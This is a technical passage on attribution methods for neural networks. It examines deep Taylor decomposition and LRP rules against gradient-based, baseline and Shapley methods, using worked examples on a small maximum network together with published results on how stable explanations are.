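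$$R_{i\leftarrow j} = w_{ij}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = \frac{v_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

These terms add up to R_j for every direction that reaches a root, so each local expansion conserves relevance, and the direction only determines how R_j is divided among the terms.

For the z-plus rule, v_i equals x_i where the weight is positive and zero elsewhere, so the direction lowers the inputs with positive weights in proportion to their values and leaves the others unchanged. The fraction then becomes the z-plus fraction. If the inputs are non-negative and the bias is not positive, this path always meets a root, because once the inputs with positive weights reach zero, every remaining term in the sum is zero or negative.

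In the maximum network from the previous section, the neuron h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has the value 2 at the input (3, 1). Three directions lead to three of the rules:

| Rule | Direction v | Root of h₁ | Terms for x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (3, 1), towards the origin | (0, 0) | 3, −1 |
| z-plus | (3, 0), lowering x₁ only | (1, 1) | 2, 0 |
| Squared weights | (1, −1), along the gradient | (2, 2) | 1, 1 |

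The output weight of h₁ is 0.5, so its relevance is 1 rather than 2. Halving the z-plus row gives the same messages as before, 1 and 0.

The condition on the bias matters in practice because ordinary trained networks contain neurons with positive biases, and a neuron such as ReLU(x + 1) has no root among non-negative inputs. When Montavon and colleagues applied the method to two large image classifiers, they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that keeps part of the relevance.

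In deeper networks, a hidden neuron's relevance no longer equals its activation times a fixed weight, because it also depends on the layers above. If the layer above uses z-plus, then

$$R_j = a_j c_j \qquad c_j = \sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+ R_k}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}$$

The factor c_j contains the activations of the whole layer and the relevances above it. Montavon and colleagues argue that c_j depends only weakly on the activations, and they treat it as a constant. The relevance then has the form of a ReLU neuron whose weights and bias are multiplied by c_j. This is called a relevance neuron, and we can expand it as before. Since c_j appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, it cancels, and the z-plus rule applies again. The same argument can be repeated layer by layer down to the input.

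This assumption can fail badly even in a network that meets the condition on biases. Take p = ReLU(x₁), q = ReLU(x₂) and f = ReLU(p + q − 1) at the input (1, 1), where f = 1. The z-plus rule gives p a relevance of 0.5, so its factor is 0.5. Lowering x₁ to 0 reaches a root for p, but both f and the factor are zero there. With x₂ fixed at 1, the actual relevance of p is x₁²/(x₁ + 1), which has a slope of zero at the root. Expanding the actual relevance at the root would therefore pass nothing to x₁, whereas z-plus passes 0.5.

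Montavon and colleagues also tried a version without the constant factor, in which they trained a small model to predict each neuron's relevance from the layer below and then decomposed that model. Its heatmaps were similar in quality to those from the constant-factor version on a two-layer network that detected a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting one. This suggests that the approximation does little visible harm in a small network, though both sets of heatmaps could share an error.

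The proof covers only one-layer networks with non-positive biases and non-negative inputs. For these networks, z-plus conserves relevance and never gives a negative score, so a zero output produces an empty heatmap rather than positive and negative scores that cancel. The proof requires only that the shares are non-negative and add up to one. An even split over all pixels also has these properties, so they can't be what makes the z-plus shares correct.

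The theory also did not account for all of the paper's results. In the supplement, LRP with hand-chosen parameters gave sharper heatmaps than deep Taylor decomposition and put less relevance on irrelevant parts of the image, although the best parameters differed between networks. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

### The objection from root points

Later papers cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust LRP heatmaps. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined whether the theory justifies that trust in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. They had reason to doubt it because Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) had found in *When Explanations Lie* that heatmaps from several such methods do not depend on the parameters of later layers.

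A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, within which the gradient is constant. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input. If the root lies elsewhere, its gradient may be unrelated to the gradient at the input, and the error has no bound. These regions can be tiny, because their number can grow exponentially with the depth of the network.

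Sixt and Landgraf prove that working layer by layer doesn't avoid the problem, even though a single neuron computes a simple function. The permitted region for a layer's root points is never larger than the linear region of the network above that layer. They also show that non-positive biases don't make the origin a valid root. For example, ReLU(x − 1) is zero at the origin, but its slope there is also zero, so the origin is in a different linear region from any input with a positive output.

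Even inside the correct region, the choice of root is wide open. The neuron h₁ is zero wherever x₁ = x₂, so every point (t, t) with t ≥ 0 is a root with permissible inputs. The straight line from (3, 1) to any of these points stays within one linear region until it reaches the root, so the expansion is exact. The terms are 3 − t for x₁ and t − 1 for x₂. If h₃ keeps its root at the origin, the final relevances are

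$$R_1 = 3 - \tfrac{t}{2} \qquad R_2 = \tfrac{t}{2}$$

Setting t = 0 gives the LRP-0 result (3, 0), and t = 1 gives the z-plus result (2.5, 0.5). With t = 6 the entire output goes to x₂, although the output at this point equals x₁. The nearest root, (2, 2), is also non-negative and gives (2, 1), but the z-plus rule does not use it. Finding the nearest permissible root is hard in general, so Montavon and colleagues restricted the search to a line segment that is certain to contain a root. This is a reasonable computational shortcut, but it means the derivation shows z-plus to be one possible choice among many.

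Sixt and Landgraf prove two general results about this freedom. In the first case, the roots are locally constant, meaning that they stay where they are when the input moves slightly. Each relevance is then a fixed slope times the distance from a fixed point. Differentiating it returns the slope, and the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the layers into the gradient of the network. The result is

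$$R_i(x) = R_i(\tilde{x}) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

If the root is at the origin and the relevance there is zero, deep Taylor decomposition reduces to gradient times input, the kind of score it was meant to improve on. If the neurons in a layer have different fixed roots, it gives gradient times input plus a term that is constant within each region.

This result does not apply to the z-plus rule because its roots change with the input. The root of h₁, for example, is (x₂, x₂). The relevance passed to the next layer down then also depends on how quickly the root changes, and the theory places no real restriction on that. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots. Their conclusion concerns the general definition, to which Montavon and colleagues add a recommendation to choose roots within the range of possible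 inputs and close to the actual one. This rules out (6, 6) as too far away, but it does not lead to z-plus either, as the point (2, 2) shows.

Sixt and Landgraf then checked where the roots lie. They built a network with three layers of ten neurons, random weights and non-positive biases, and explicitly calculated the roots for four rules: LRP-0, LRP-gamma with γ = 1, the squared-weight rule and z-plus. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Points in the same region must have equal gradients, but points in different regions can too, so the test could miss roots outside the input's region. It still found such roots for all four rules. Some roots even produced exactly the same network output as the original input, so moving to them removed none of the output to be explained.

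This network is very small and untrained. It is still a sufficient counterexample, because the theory needs every root to lie in the right region. It doesn't show how often roots fall outside the right region in a trained image classifier, though Sixt and Landgraf expect the problem to get worse as the number of regions grows. Smooth activation functions would remove the boundaries between regions, but each layer of the recursion would then add a higher-order derivative, and nobody knows how such a chain of derivatives behaves.

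The z-plus rule can still be useful. Its shares add up to the total, and it may do well in experiments. But the case for using it has to rest on experimental results, because its derivation relies on an approximation that nothing in the method enforces and on a root chosen for convenience.

### LRP-0 and the gradient

The equality of LRP-0 and gradient times input needs no approximation. It holds in ReLU networks if the denominators include the biases. Sixt and Landgraf credit Shrikumar and colleagues with first noting this in 2016, followed by Kindermans and colleagues in the same year and Ancona and colleagues in 2018. The proof works downwards from the output, where the relevance is f and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1. Suppose that every neuron in some layer has the relevance

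$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

LRP-0 then gives neuron i in the layer below

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\frac{a_j}{z_j}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The sum z_j includes the bias. The ratio a_j/z_j is 1 if neuron j is active, because its activation then equals this sum, and 0 if it is inactive. These are the slopes of the ReLU function in the two cases, so the remaining sum is the chain-rule expression for the derivative of f with respect to a_i. R_i therefore equals a_i times that derivative, and the same step applies to every layer down to the input.

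Both conditions are necessary. With other activation functions, the ratio a_j/z_j is not the slope. At z = 2, for example, tanh has a value of 0.964 and a slope of only 0.07. LRP-0 multiplies by 0.964/2 = 0.48, almost seven times the slope that the gradient uses. Leaving the biases out of the denominators also breaks the equality. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, the output is 2 and gradient times input is 3. LRP-0 with the bias also gives 3/2 × 2 = 3, but the version derived from Taylor expansion omits the bias and gives 3/3 × 2 = 2.

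Sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, but in a ReLU network the contributions LRP-0 assigns can be computed from the gradient and the input alone. Propagating relevance backwards through every layer therefore adds no information beyond these two. If the gradient changes abruptly between two nearly identical images, LRP-0 also changes abruptly at every nonzero pixel.

In such networks, only the modified rules can improve on gradient times input. Z-plus differs from squared gradients in both the multiplication by the input and the sharing rule, so only a comparison with gradient times input isolates the effect of the rule.

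### Biases and baselines

Gradient times input has a blind spot that LRP-0 inherits. Consider

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the output is therefore 1, whereas it would be 0 if x were 0. Gradient times input still gives x a score of 0, because the hidden neuron is inactive and the gradient is zero. LRP-0 also gives x a score of 0, because the output neuron receives 0 from the hidden neuron and 1 from its own bias, so all the relevance goes to the bias.

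The z-plus rule doesn't help, since the hidden neuron still contributes zero. Bach and colleagues' option of redistributing the bias's relevance to the inputs gives x the full relevance of 1, but only because x is the only input. With several features, an equal split would not reflect which of them had switched the hidden neuron off.

Methods with an explicit baseline avoid this problem by decomposing f(x) − f(x′) instead of f(x). For integrated gradients from the baseline x′ = 0 to x = 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the change in x of 2 gives x a score of 1.

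DeepLIFT reaches the same answer by replacing each neuron's slope with the change in its activation between the two points, divided by the change in its sum. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the hidden neuron's sum falls from 1 to −1 and its activation falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is ½. The weights from x to the hidden neuron and from the hidden neuron to the output are both −1, so the score is (−1) × ½ × (−1) × 2 = 1.

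The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, switches features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. Here there is only one feature, so it receives the full difference of 1.

For the maximum of two inputs at (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), changing x₁ from its baseline value adds 3 if x₁ changes first and 2 if it changes second. Changing x₂ adds 1 if it changes first and 0 if it changes second. The Shapley values are the averages of these effects, 2.5 and 0.5, which z-plus happened to match in the three-neuron network. Integrated gradients gives (3, 0) because x₁ is the larger input all along the straight line from the baseline.

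| Method | Maximum at (3, 1) | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | 3, 0 | 0 |
| z-plus, three-neuron network | 2.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline 0 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, baseline 0 | 3, 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, baseline 0 | 2.5, 0.5 | 1 |

LRP-0, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agree in the first column because the network has no biases. Scaling the input of a bias-free ReLU network up or down doesn't switch any neuron on or off, so the gradient is the same all the way from the origin to the input, and its average along that path equals its value at the input. DeepLIFT's ratios also equal the ordinary slopes, because every sum and activation is zero at the baseline. The choice between these methods therefore matters only when the network has biases or the baseline isn't zero.

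An explicit baseline solves the problem of bias absorption, but it requires us to choose the baseline. If we start from x′ = 1 in the saturated example, the output is already 1 at the baseline, so there is no difference to explain and all three baseline methods give 0. This answer and the earlier one compare the input with different alternatives, so neither is wrong.

The Shapley value has a stronger theoretical basis than deep Taylor decomposition. Sixt and Landgraf point out that four axioms determine the Shapley value uniquely, and that no comparable result exists for deep Taylor decomposition. But the Shapley value is unique only after one defines what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey list several options: setting the missing feature to a fixed baseline, drawing its value from a reference distribution, or averaging the output over cases in the data that match the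 known features. These options give different results when features depend on one another.

For instance, suppose x₂ is always a third of x₁ in the data. Knowing either input then reveals the other, and the average output given either one is 3. The last definition therefore gives the two inputs equal credit, whereas a fixed baseline of zero gives x₁ five times as much as x₂. The exact calculation also takes too much computation for an image, since d features have 2^d subsets.

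Such disagreements are common outside small examples. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can satisfy a certain small set of reasonable requirements at once. Sarpong and Commey think that which of two explanations is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

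### Different networks for the same function

LRP does not satisfy implementation invariance, a proposed axiom that requires two networks with the same output for every input to receive the same explanations. Sundararajan and colleagues made it a requirement when they proposed integrated gradients in 2017. Integrated gradients satisfies the axiom because it uses only the gradient of the overall function, and the Shapley value does because it uses only outputs.

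For non-negative inputs, we can also write the maximum as

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

This network has two hidden neurons instead of three. At (3, 1), their activations are 2 and 1. Under z-plus, the first neuron passes its relevance of 2 to x₁, and the second passes its relevance of 1 to x₂. The result is (2, 1), where the three-neuron network gave (2.5, 0.5). The match with the Shapley value was a property of the first network, not of the rule. Here are the other rules, again with LRP-0 in the top layer:

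| Rule in the lower layer | Three hidden neurons | Two hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 2.2, 0.07 | 2, −0.17 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 2.7, 0.3 | 2.4, 0.6 |
| z-plus | 2.5, 0.5 | 2, 1 |

LRP-0 gives the same result because it equals gradient times input. The other rules give different results, and LRP-epsilon changes the sign of x₂'s relevance.

A less natural rewriting can reverse the z-plus result. We replace the neuron ReLU(x₂) with two copies of itself that have output weights of 10 and −9, which leaves the network's output unchanged. But z-plus in both layers ignores the negative copy and divides the output of 3 in proportion to the remaining contributions, which are 10 from the positive copy and 2 from ReLU(x₁ − x₂). It therefore assigns 2.5 to x₂ and 0.5 to x₁. Nobody would design such a network by hand, but training does not prevent neurons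 from partly cancelling one another.

Merging batch normalisation into a neighbouring layer can also change the relevance scores that the modified LRP rules produce, even though the network still computes the same function.

Defenders of LRP can reply that the axiom is the wrong requirement. *Attribution* can mean an account of how a particular network reached its output, and two networks can reach the same output in different ways. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) contrasts this with methods based on the Shapley value, which treat the model as a black box and measure the marginal contributions of its inputs relative to a baseline. Backward methods instead describe how relevance moves through the network's internal parts. An engineer looking for a faulty neuron needs an explanation that depends on the neurons. A method that gave both versions of the maximum the same internal account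 would hide a real difference between them.

This is a good defence of relevance scores for hidden neurons. It works less well for heatmaps over the input, because people commonly read those as showing what the prediction depends on, which is the same in both networks. It also doesn't help choose a rule, since LRP-gamma and z-plus both depend on the computation but disagree about both versions of the maximum. Anyone who uses this defence also needs to show that the internal scores match what the neurons do, for example by altering the neurons and observing the output.

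### Backward attribution as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* describes exactly what several backward methods compute. It builds on a 2025 result by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, who showed that a ReLU network's output equals the value of a game between two players. The game starts at the output neuron and moves down one layer per round, and the input values determine the final payoffs. A ReLU activation is the larger of zero and the neuron's sum, which corresponds to a player choosing between stopping with a payoff of zero and continuing, which is worth the sum. The turn passes to the opponent when the game follows a negative weight.

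When both players follow their best strategies, the game produces a distribution of paths from the output to the input. The paper counts how often these paths visit each neuron, weighting each visit by the strength of the connections along the way. In one version of the game, the network's weights determine the probability of moving to each lower neuron. The gradient is then the weighted number of visits on the player's turn minus the weighted number on the opponent's turn.

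In the version for LRP, the player chooses where to move next. The reward for moving to an input is the logarithm of that input's contribution, plus a bonus for keeping the choice random, scaled by a parameter τ. The player does best by choosing each input with a probability proportional to its contribution raised to the power 1/τ. For h₃ in the maximum network, the contributions are 3 and 1. With τ = 1, the probabilities are ¾ and ¼, the usual LRP shares. With τ = ½ they become 9/10 and 1/10, and with a very large τ they are nearly equal.

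The paper proves that, at τ = 1, the weighted visits reproduce LRP-alpha-beta exactly in ReLU networks, for general α and β. Deep Taylor decomposition had covered only z-plus. In the game, ε corresponds to an option to stop early for a payoff of log ε.

Unlike the deep Taylor derivation, this result doesn't need a nearly constant factor or a root in the right linear region. But it only translates each rule into a game whose best strategies reproduce that rule, and the user still has to choose the game. The values of α and β remain free, and the only reason to set τ = 1 is that it reproduces the existing rule. Designing the payoffs therefore leaves the user the same kind of freedom that Sixt and Landgraf found in choosing the root points.

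The account makes the defence of implementation-dependent explanations more precise. If the aim is to explain the network's computation, the distribution of paths describes it more fully than the heatmap, which shows only where the paths end. Two networks can have similar heatmaps but very different paths, so the paper proposes measuring the distance between their path distributions.

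## Why gradients fluctuate and which rules damp the fluctuation

The mathematics does not determine a single propagation rule, so the case for any rule depends on how its explanations behave. Montavon and colleagues argue that a network's output can change smoothly from one input to the next while its gradient changes erratically, which makes explanations built on the gradient noisy. They claim that the rules derived from deep Taylor decomposition, such as z-plus, avoid this problem. The claim does not extend to other rules, and LRP-0 clearly has the problem.

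### How a smooth output can have an erratic gradient

When an input crosses from one linear region of a ReLU network into another, a neuron switches on or off, and the gradient jumps by that neuron's contribution to it. The output doesn't jump, because the neuron's activation is zero at the boundary.

Many small jumps can hide inside a nearly straight function. The function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying it to its own output doubles the number of peaks, so ten applications produce 1,024 straight pieces, with slopes of 1,024 and −1,024. Now consider

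$$f(x) = x + \frac{t^{(10)}(x)}{1024}$$

where t⁽¹⁰⁾ means t applied ten times. This function never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope alternates between 2 and 0, and its squared sensitivity between 4 and 0. Ten hidden layers of three neurons are enough to compute it.

That network is contrived, but Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied ordinary networks with random weights, as they are before training. Their simplest networks had one number as input and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and they computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise (a series of unrelated random numbers), an effect they call shattering.

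Their explanation counts paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over paths, and each path adds the product of its weights if every neuron along it is active. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients at two inputs are similar only to the extent that the inputs share active paths. Suppose that each input activates half the neurons in every layer, and that a quarter are active for both. Each layer then halves the shared fraction, and after L layers the correlation between the two gradients is

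$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay. In the simplest case, each layer doubles the variance of the gradient but multiplies the covariance by 3/2, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L. At ten layers the correlation is about 0.056, compared with 0.001 without skip connections. If the network also uses batch normalisation and multiplies each layer's addition by a factor β, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/(β√L). For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.7 when β = 0.1 and 0.1 when β = 1.

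These formulas assume that only a quarter of the neurons are active for both inputs, as independent coin flips would produce. Two nearly identical images share far more active neurons, so the formulas don't describe them. The evidence about neighbouring inputs comes from the experiment with 256 points. Batch normalisation also matters for the assumption. Balduzzi and colleagues found that without it, neurons deep in the network tended to be active for all inputs or for none, and a neuron that never switches causes no jumps. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect shattering to decrease during training, so their results can't show how noisy the gradients of a trained classifier are.

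Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, gradually changed an image by a tiny amount in a random direction. The first and last versions looked the same to a person, and a trained image classifier classified every version correctly. The slopes for one pixel's red, green and blue values still changed considerably along the way, even relative to the largest slope in the image. This example covers only one pixel in one picture, but it shows that training need not remove the fluctuation.

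### Continuity in the maximum network

Montavon and colleagues call the desired property explanation continuity: nearly equivalent inputs should receive nearly equivalent explanations. They measure it by the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the input:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\|R(x) - R(x')\|_1}{\|x - x'\|_2}$$

The numerator adds up the absolute changes in all the scores, and the denominator is the ordinary distance between the inputs. A lower value means a more continuous explanation.

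The maximum network has a boundary where its two inputs are equal. If we move the input from (2.01, 1.99) to (1.99, 2.01), a distance of 0.028, the output is 2.01 at both ends. The table gives the scores of x₁ and x₂, with LRP-0 in the top layer as before. The last column is the ratio for this one pair of points.

| Method, or rule in the lower layer | At (2.01, 1.99) | At (1.99, 2.01) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
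| Squared sensitivity | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 71 |
| Gradient times input, LRP-0 | 2.01, 0 | 0, 2.01 | 142 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 0.001 | 1.96, 0.05 | 0.05, 1.96 | 135 |
| LRP-epsilon, ε = 1 | 0.824, 0.776 | 0.776, 0.824 | 3.3 |
| LRP-gamma, γ = 1 | 1.025, 0.985 | 0.985, 1.025 | 2.8 |
| z-plus | 1.015, 0.995 | 0.995, 1.015 | 1.4 |

The gradient also jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Moving the two points closer to the boundary makes the first two ratios grow without limit, while the ratio for z-plus stays at or below √2 (about 1.41) for all non-negative inputs. Halving every score halves the ratio, so the row for squared sensitivity is not directly comparable with the others.

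LRP-0 distributes exactly 2.01 at both points, so conservation does nothing to prevent the jump.

### The vanishing denominator

The jump under LRP-0 comes from the neuron h₁, which is almost inactive. At (2.01, 1.99), its inputs contribute 2.01 and −1.99, so its activation is 0.02 and its relevance is 0.01. LRP-0 divides each contribution by their sum, 0.02, which gives multipliers of 100.5 and −99.5. Multiplying these by the relevance gives messages of 1.005 to x₁ and −0.995 to x₂. A neuron with 0.5% of the total relevance therefore moves about half of the output from x₂ to x₁.

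The messages from h₁ don't shrink with its activation. The relevance of h₁ is always half its activation, so the relevance and the denominator shrink together and their quotient stays at 0.5. The messages disappear only when h₁ switches off, at which point h₂ switches on and sends messages of the opposite sign.

The z-plus rule divides by the sum of the positive contributions, 2.01, instead of the net sum, 0.02, so h₁ can pass on no more than its relevance of 0.01. With γ = 1, LRP-gamma has a denominator of 4.02 − 1.99 = 2.03, and its messages are 0.020 and −0.010. LRP-alpha-beta uses separate denominators for positive and negative contributions, so with α = 2 and β = 1 its messages are 0.02 and −0.01. Under all three rules, the messages shrink to zero as the neuron becomes inactive.

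LRP-epsilon damps the fluctuation only if ε is large compared with the activations that cause it. With ε = 1, the messages from h₁ are about 0.02 and −0.02, but the inputs receive only 1.60 of the output of 2.01. With ε = 0.001, the messages at this point keep 95% of their LRP-0 size. They fade to zero, but almost all of the change happens very close to the boundary, so in practice the explanation still jumps.

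A positive bias can cause the same problem even under z-plus. The neuron ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1) outputs 1.01 at both (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01). If the denominator leaves out the bias, z-plus assigns the whole 1.01 to x₁ at the first point and to x₂ at the second. Treating the bias as an extra neuron, as Montavon and colleagues did for large classifiers, reduces that input's share to 0.01.

LRP-gamma has a similar weakness. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan, 2025) points out that its denominator can approach zero when γ is too small. For example, a neuron with contributions of 1 and −3 can be active because of a bias of 2.5. If the denominator leaves out the bias, it is 3 − 3 = 0 for γ = 2. The paper's sufficient condition for avoiding this requires γ above 9 for this neuron.

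In a deep network the amplification can multiply from layer to layer. Maess, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, derive a limit for LRP-gamma. Let c be the largest ratio of negative to positive contributions at any neuron in a layer, which they assume to be below 1. That layer can then increase the total absolute relevance by at most a factor of

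$$1 + \frac{2c}{1 - c + \gamma}$$

For the contributions 5 and −4.9, c is 0.98. The factor is 99 with γ = 0, about 2.9 with γ = 1 and about 1.2 with γ = 10. Over ten such layers, the limits for these three values of γ are roughly 10²⁰, 45,000 and 6. These are worst cases, but they show why a small γ can help a lot and why increasing it further helps less and less.

Binder and colleagues derive limits for LRP-alpha-beta that do not depend on the size of the weights, whereas the usual limit on the gradient is the product of all the layers' weight norms. With β = 0, relevance stays between zero and the full output. With β above zero, the limit grows exponentially with depth, and for 16 layers and β = 1 the possible range is about 3.2 billion times the output. We can infer little about actual heatmaps from such a loose limit, but Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2, β = 1 worked well on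 one image classifier, while α = 1, β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one.

Both papers limit the size of relevance, which is weaker than limiting how much it changes. For example, giving all of a max-pooling unit's relevance to its larger input never amplifies relevance, but the relevance of the two inputs still jumps from (2.01, 0) to (0, 2.01) when the other input becomes the larger one. Small messages make large swings less likely, but relevance is continuous only if each input's share also changes gradually.

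### Averaging the gradient instead

Smilkov and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the gradient. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input several times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy, and averages the results:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \eta_k), \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here n is the number of copies and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the inputs of the maximum network range from 0 to 4 and σ is a tenth of that range, the average gradient over many copies is (0.514, 0.486) at (2.01, 1.99) and (0.486, 0.514) at (1.99, 2.01), so the jump is gone. At (3, 1), far from the boundary, almost every copy has the same gradient and the average is still (1, 0). SmoothGrad therefore changes the result mainly where the gradient fluctuates, whereas z-plus gives (2.5, 0.5) even at (3, 1).

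The average still measures sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood of the input instead of at a single point. Multiplying it by the input gives something close to a decomposition, although the terms need not sum exactly to the output.

Smilkov and colleagues judged their heatmaps by eye. They preferred noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range, though the best level varied between images, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. They also acknowledged that the sharper heatmaps might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that some noisy copies contain values outside the range of valid inputs, and that these copies add noise of their own to the average.

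Averaging can also help LRP. Montavon and colleagues suggest shifting the image by a few pixels in various directions, shifting each heatmap back, and averaging them to remove visual artefacts. The limits that Binder and colleagues prove for z-plus imply that with 738 independently altered copies, the average share of relevance in a chosen region has at least a 95% chance of being within 5 percentage points of its long-run value. This number is pessimistic because the calculation doesn't account for how much the heatmaps actually vary.

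### Curvature and the distance an explanation can move

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) analyze instability geometrically in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. All the inputs that give a network the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the gradient's direction changes quickly while the output stays constant, the surface must be strongly curved.

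The maximum network outputs 2.01 along two straight lines that meet at a right angle at (2.01, 2.01). The points (2.01, 1.99) and (1.99, 2.01) lie on either side of this corner, 0.04 apart along the lines. The gradient turns by 90 degrees at the corner, where the curvature is infinite.

To obtain a finite limit, Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that rounds off the kink:

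$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

This β is unrelated to the one in LRP-alpha-beta. A large β makes softplus nearly identical to ReLU, and a small β makes the bend more gradual. They then prove that for two nearby inputs p and p₀ with the same output,

$$\|n(p) - n(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d(p, p_0)$$

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the strongest curvature in the neighbourhood, d is the distance along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The theorem requires that the gradient not become arbitrarily small. Two inputs can be close in a straight line but far apart along a folded surface, in which case the theorem allows a large change in the explanation.

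The result suggests stabilising a heatmap by computing it from a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU. In the maximum network with β = 1, the gradient becomes (0.496, 0.486) at (2.01, 1.99) and (0.486, 0.496) at (1.99, 2.01). Dombrowski and colleagues prove that for a network with one layer, this substitution is equivalent to SmoothGrad with infinitely many noisy copies of the input and a suitable noise distribution. For deeper networks, they observed only that the heatmaps look similar. The method takes one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad takes one for each noisy copy. But the heatmap describes a modified network, and the user has to assume that the modification doesn't change the reasons for the prediction.

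The theorem covers the gradient but not LRP. Dombrowski and colleagues altered images imperceptibly so that the heatmap matched a target they chose while the output stayed almost the same. This worked against z-plus as well as gradient methods. Smoothing the network made both kinds of explanation harder to manipulate. So removing the vanishing denominator prevents one kind of jump, but many small changes across a deep network can still add up to a different heatmap.

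*A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) uses the derivative of the explanation to estimate the largest possible change in the explanation. For the raw gradient of a ReLU network, that derivative is zero inside each linear region and undefined at the boundaries, so this kind of estimate also needs a smooth network to be informative.

### What damping costs

An explanation that never changes has perfect continuity but contains no information about the input. Dividing the output equally among the inputs is a poor way to explain it, yet this rule scores better than z-plus on continuity. In the maximum network it gives (1.005, 1.005) at both points, and its worst ratio over all non-negative inputs is 1, compared with 1.41 for z-plus. A stability score is therefore useful only alongside a test of whether the explanation depends on the right things.

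Maess and colleagues measure this trade-off. For a single image, they put the normalised heatmaps for all the output neurons side by side in a matrix and compute its singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors in independent directions. They take a small largest singular value as a sign of stability. But if all the other values are zero, the heatmaps for different classes differ only in scale, as happens with the equal split. Their combined score divides the overall size of the singular values by the largest one, so an equal split receives the lowest possible score of 1.

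Some jumps in the gradient are also correct. At (2.01, 1.99) the output equals x₁, and a change of less than 0.02 in x₂ cannot raise it. At (1.99, 2.01) the roles are reversed. The gradient is accurate at both points for very small changes. The z-plus scores show a near tie, which is more useful if differences of 0.02 are measurement noise. If the boundary separates two cases that the user needs to distinguish, damping makes them harder to tell apart.

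The right amount of damping depends on the network. Maess and colleagues propose that a moderate γ can give stable explanations that still differ between classes. The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2026), the later version of the paper by Binder and colleagues, reports that too low a γ or too high a β made explanations less faithful in deletion tests on three image classifiers. For one of them, SwinV2-Tiny, it shows γ = 10 as too low and γ = 1,000 as suitable. At γ = 1,000, a positive contribution counts 1,001 times as much as a negative one of the same size, so the rule is almost identical to z-plus and removes nearly all evidence against the prediction.

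## Measured stability of explanations

In the worked examples, z-plus explanations change less than gradients when the input changes slightly. Measurements on trained networks mostly support this for z-plus, but not for every LRP rule. Explanations that are stable under random noise may still change when someone retrains the network or shifts the scale of its inputs.

### A digit moving across the image

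Montavon and colleagues tested a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by moving a "2" from left to right across the image. At each position they explained the score for "2" with squared sensitivity, a simple Taylor decomposition of the whole network, and the deep Taylor rules, which use z-plus in the hidden layers. They added up the pixel scores in each quarter of the image and plotted the four totals. As the digit moves, relevance should pass gradually from the left quarters to the right ones.

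The network's output varied fairly little along the way, but the totals for squared sensitivity and simple Taylor decomposition varied strongly. Only the deep Taylor totals changed reasonably smoothly.

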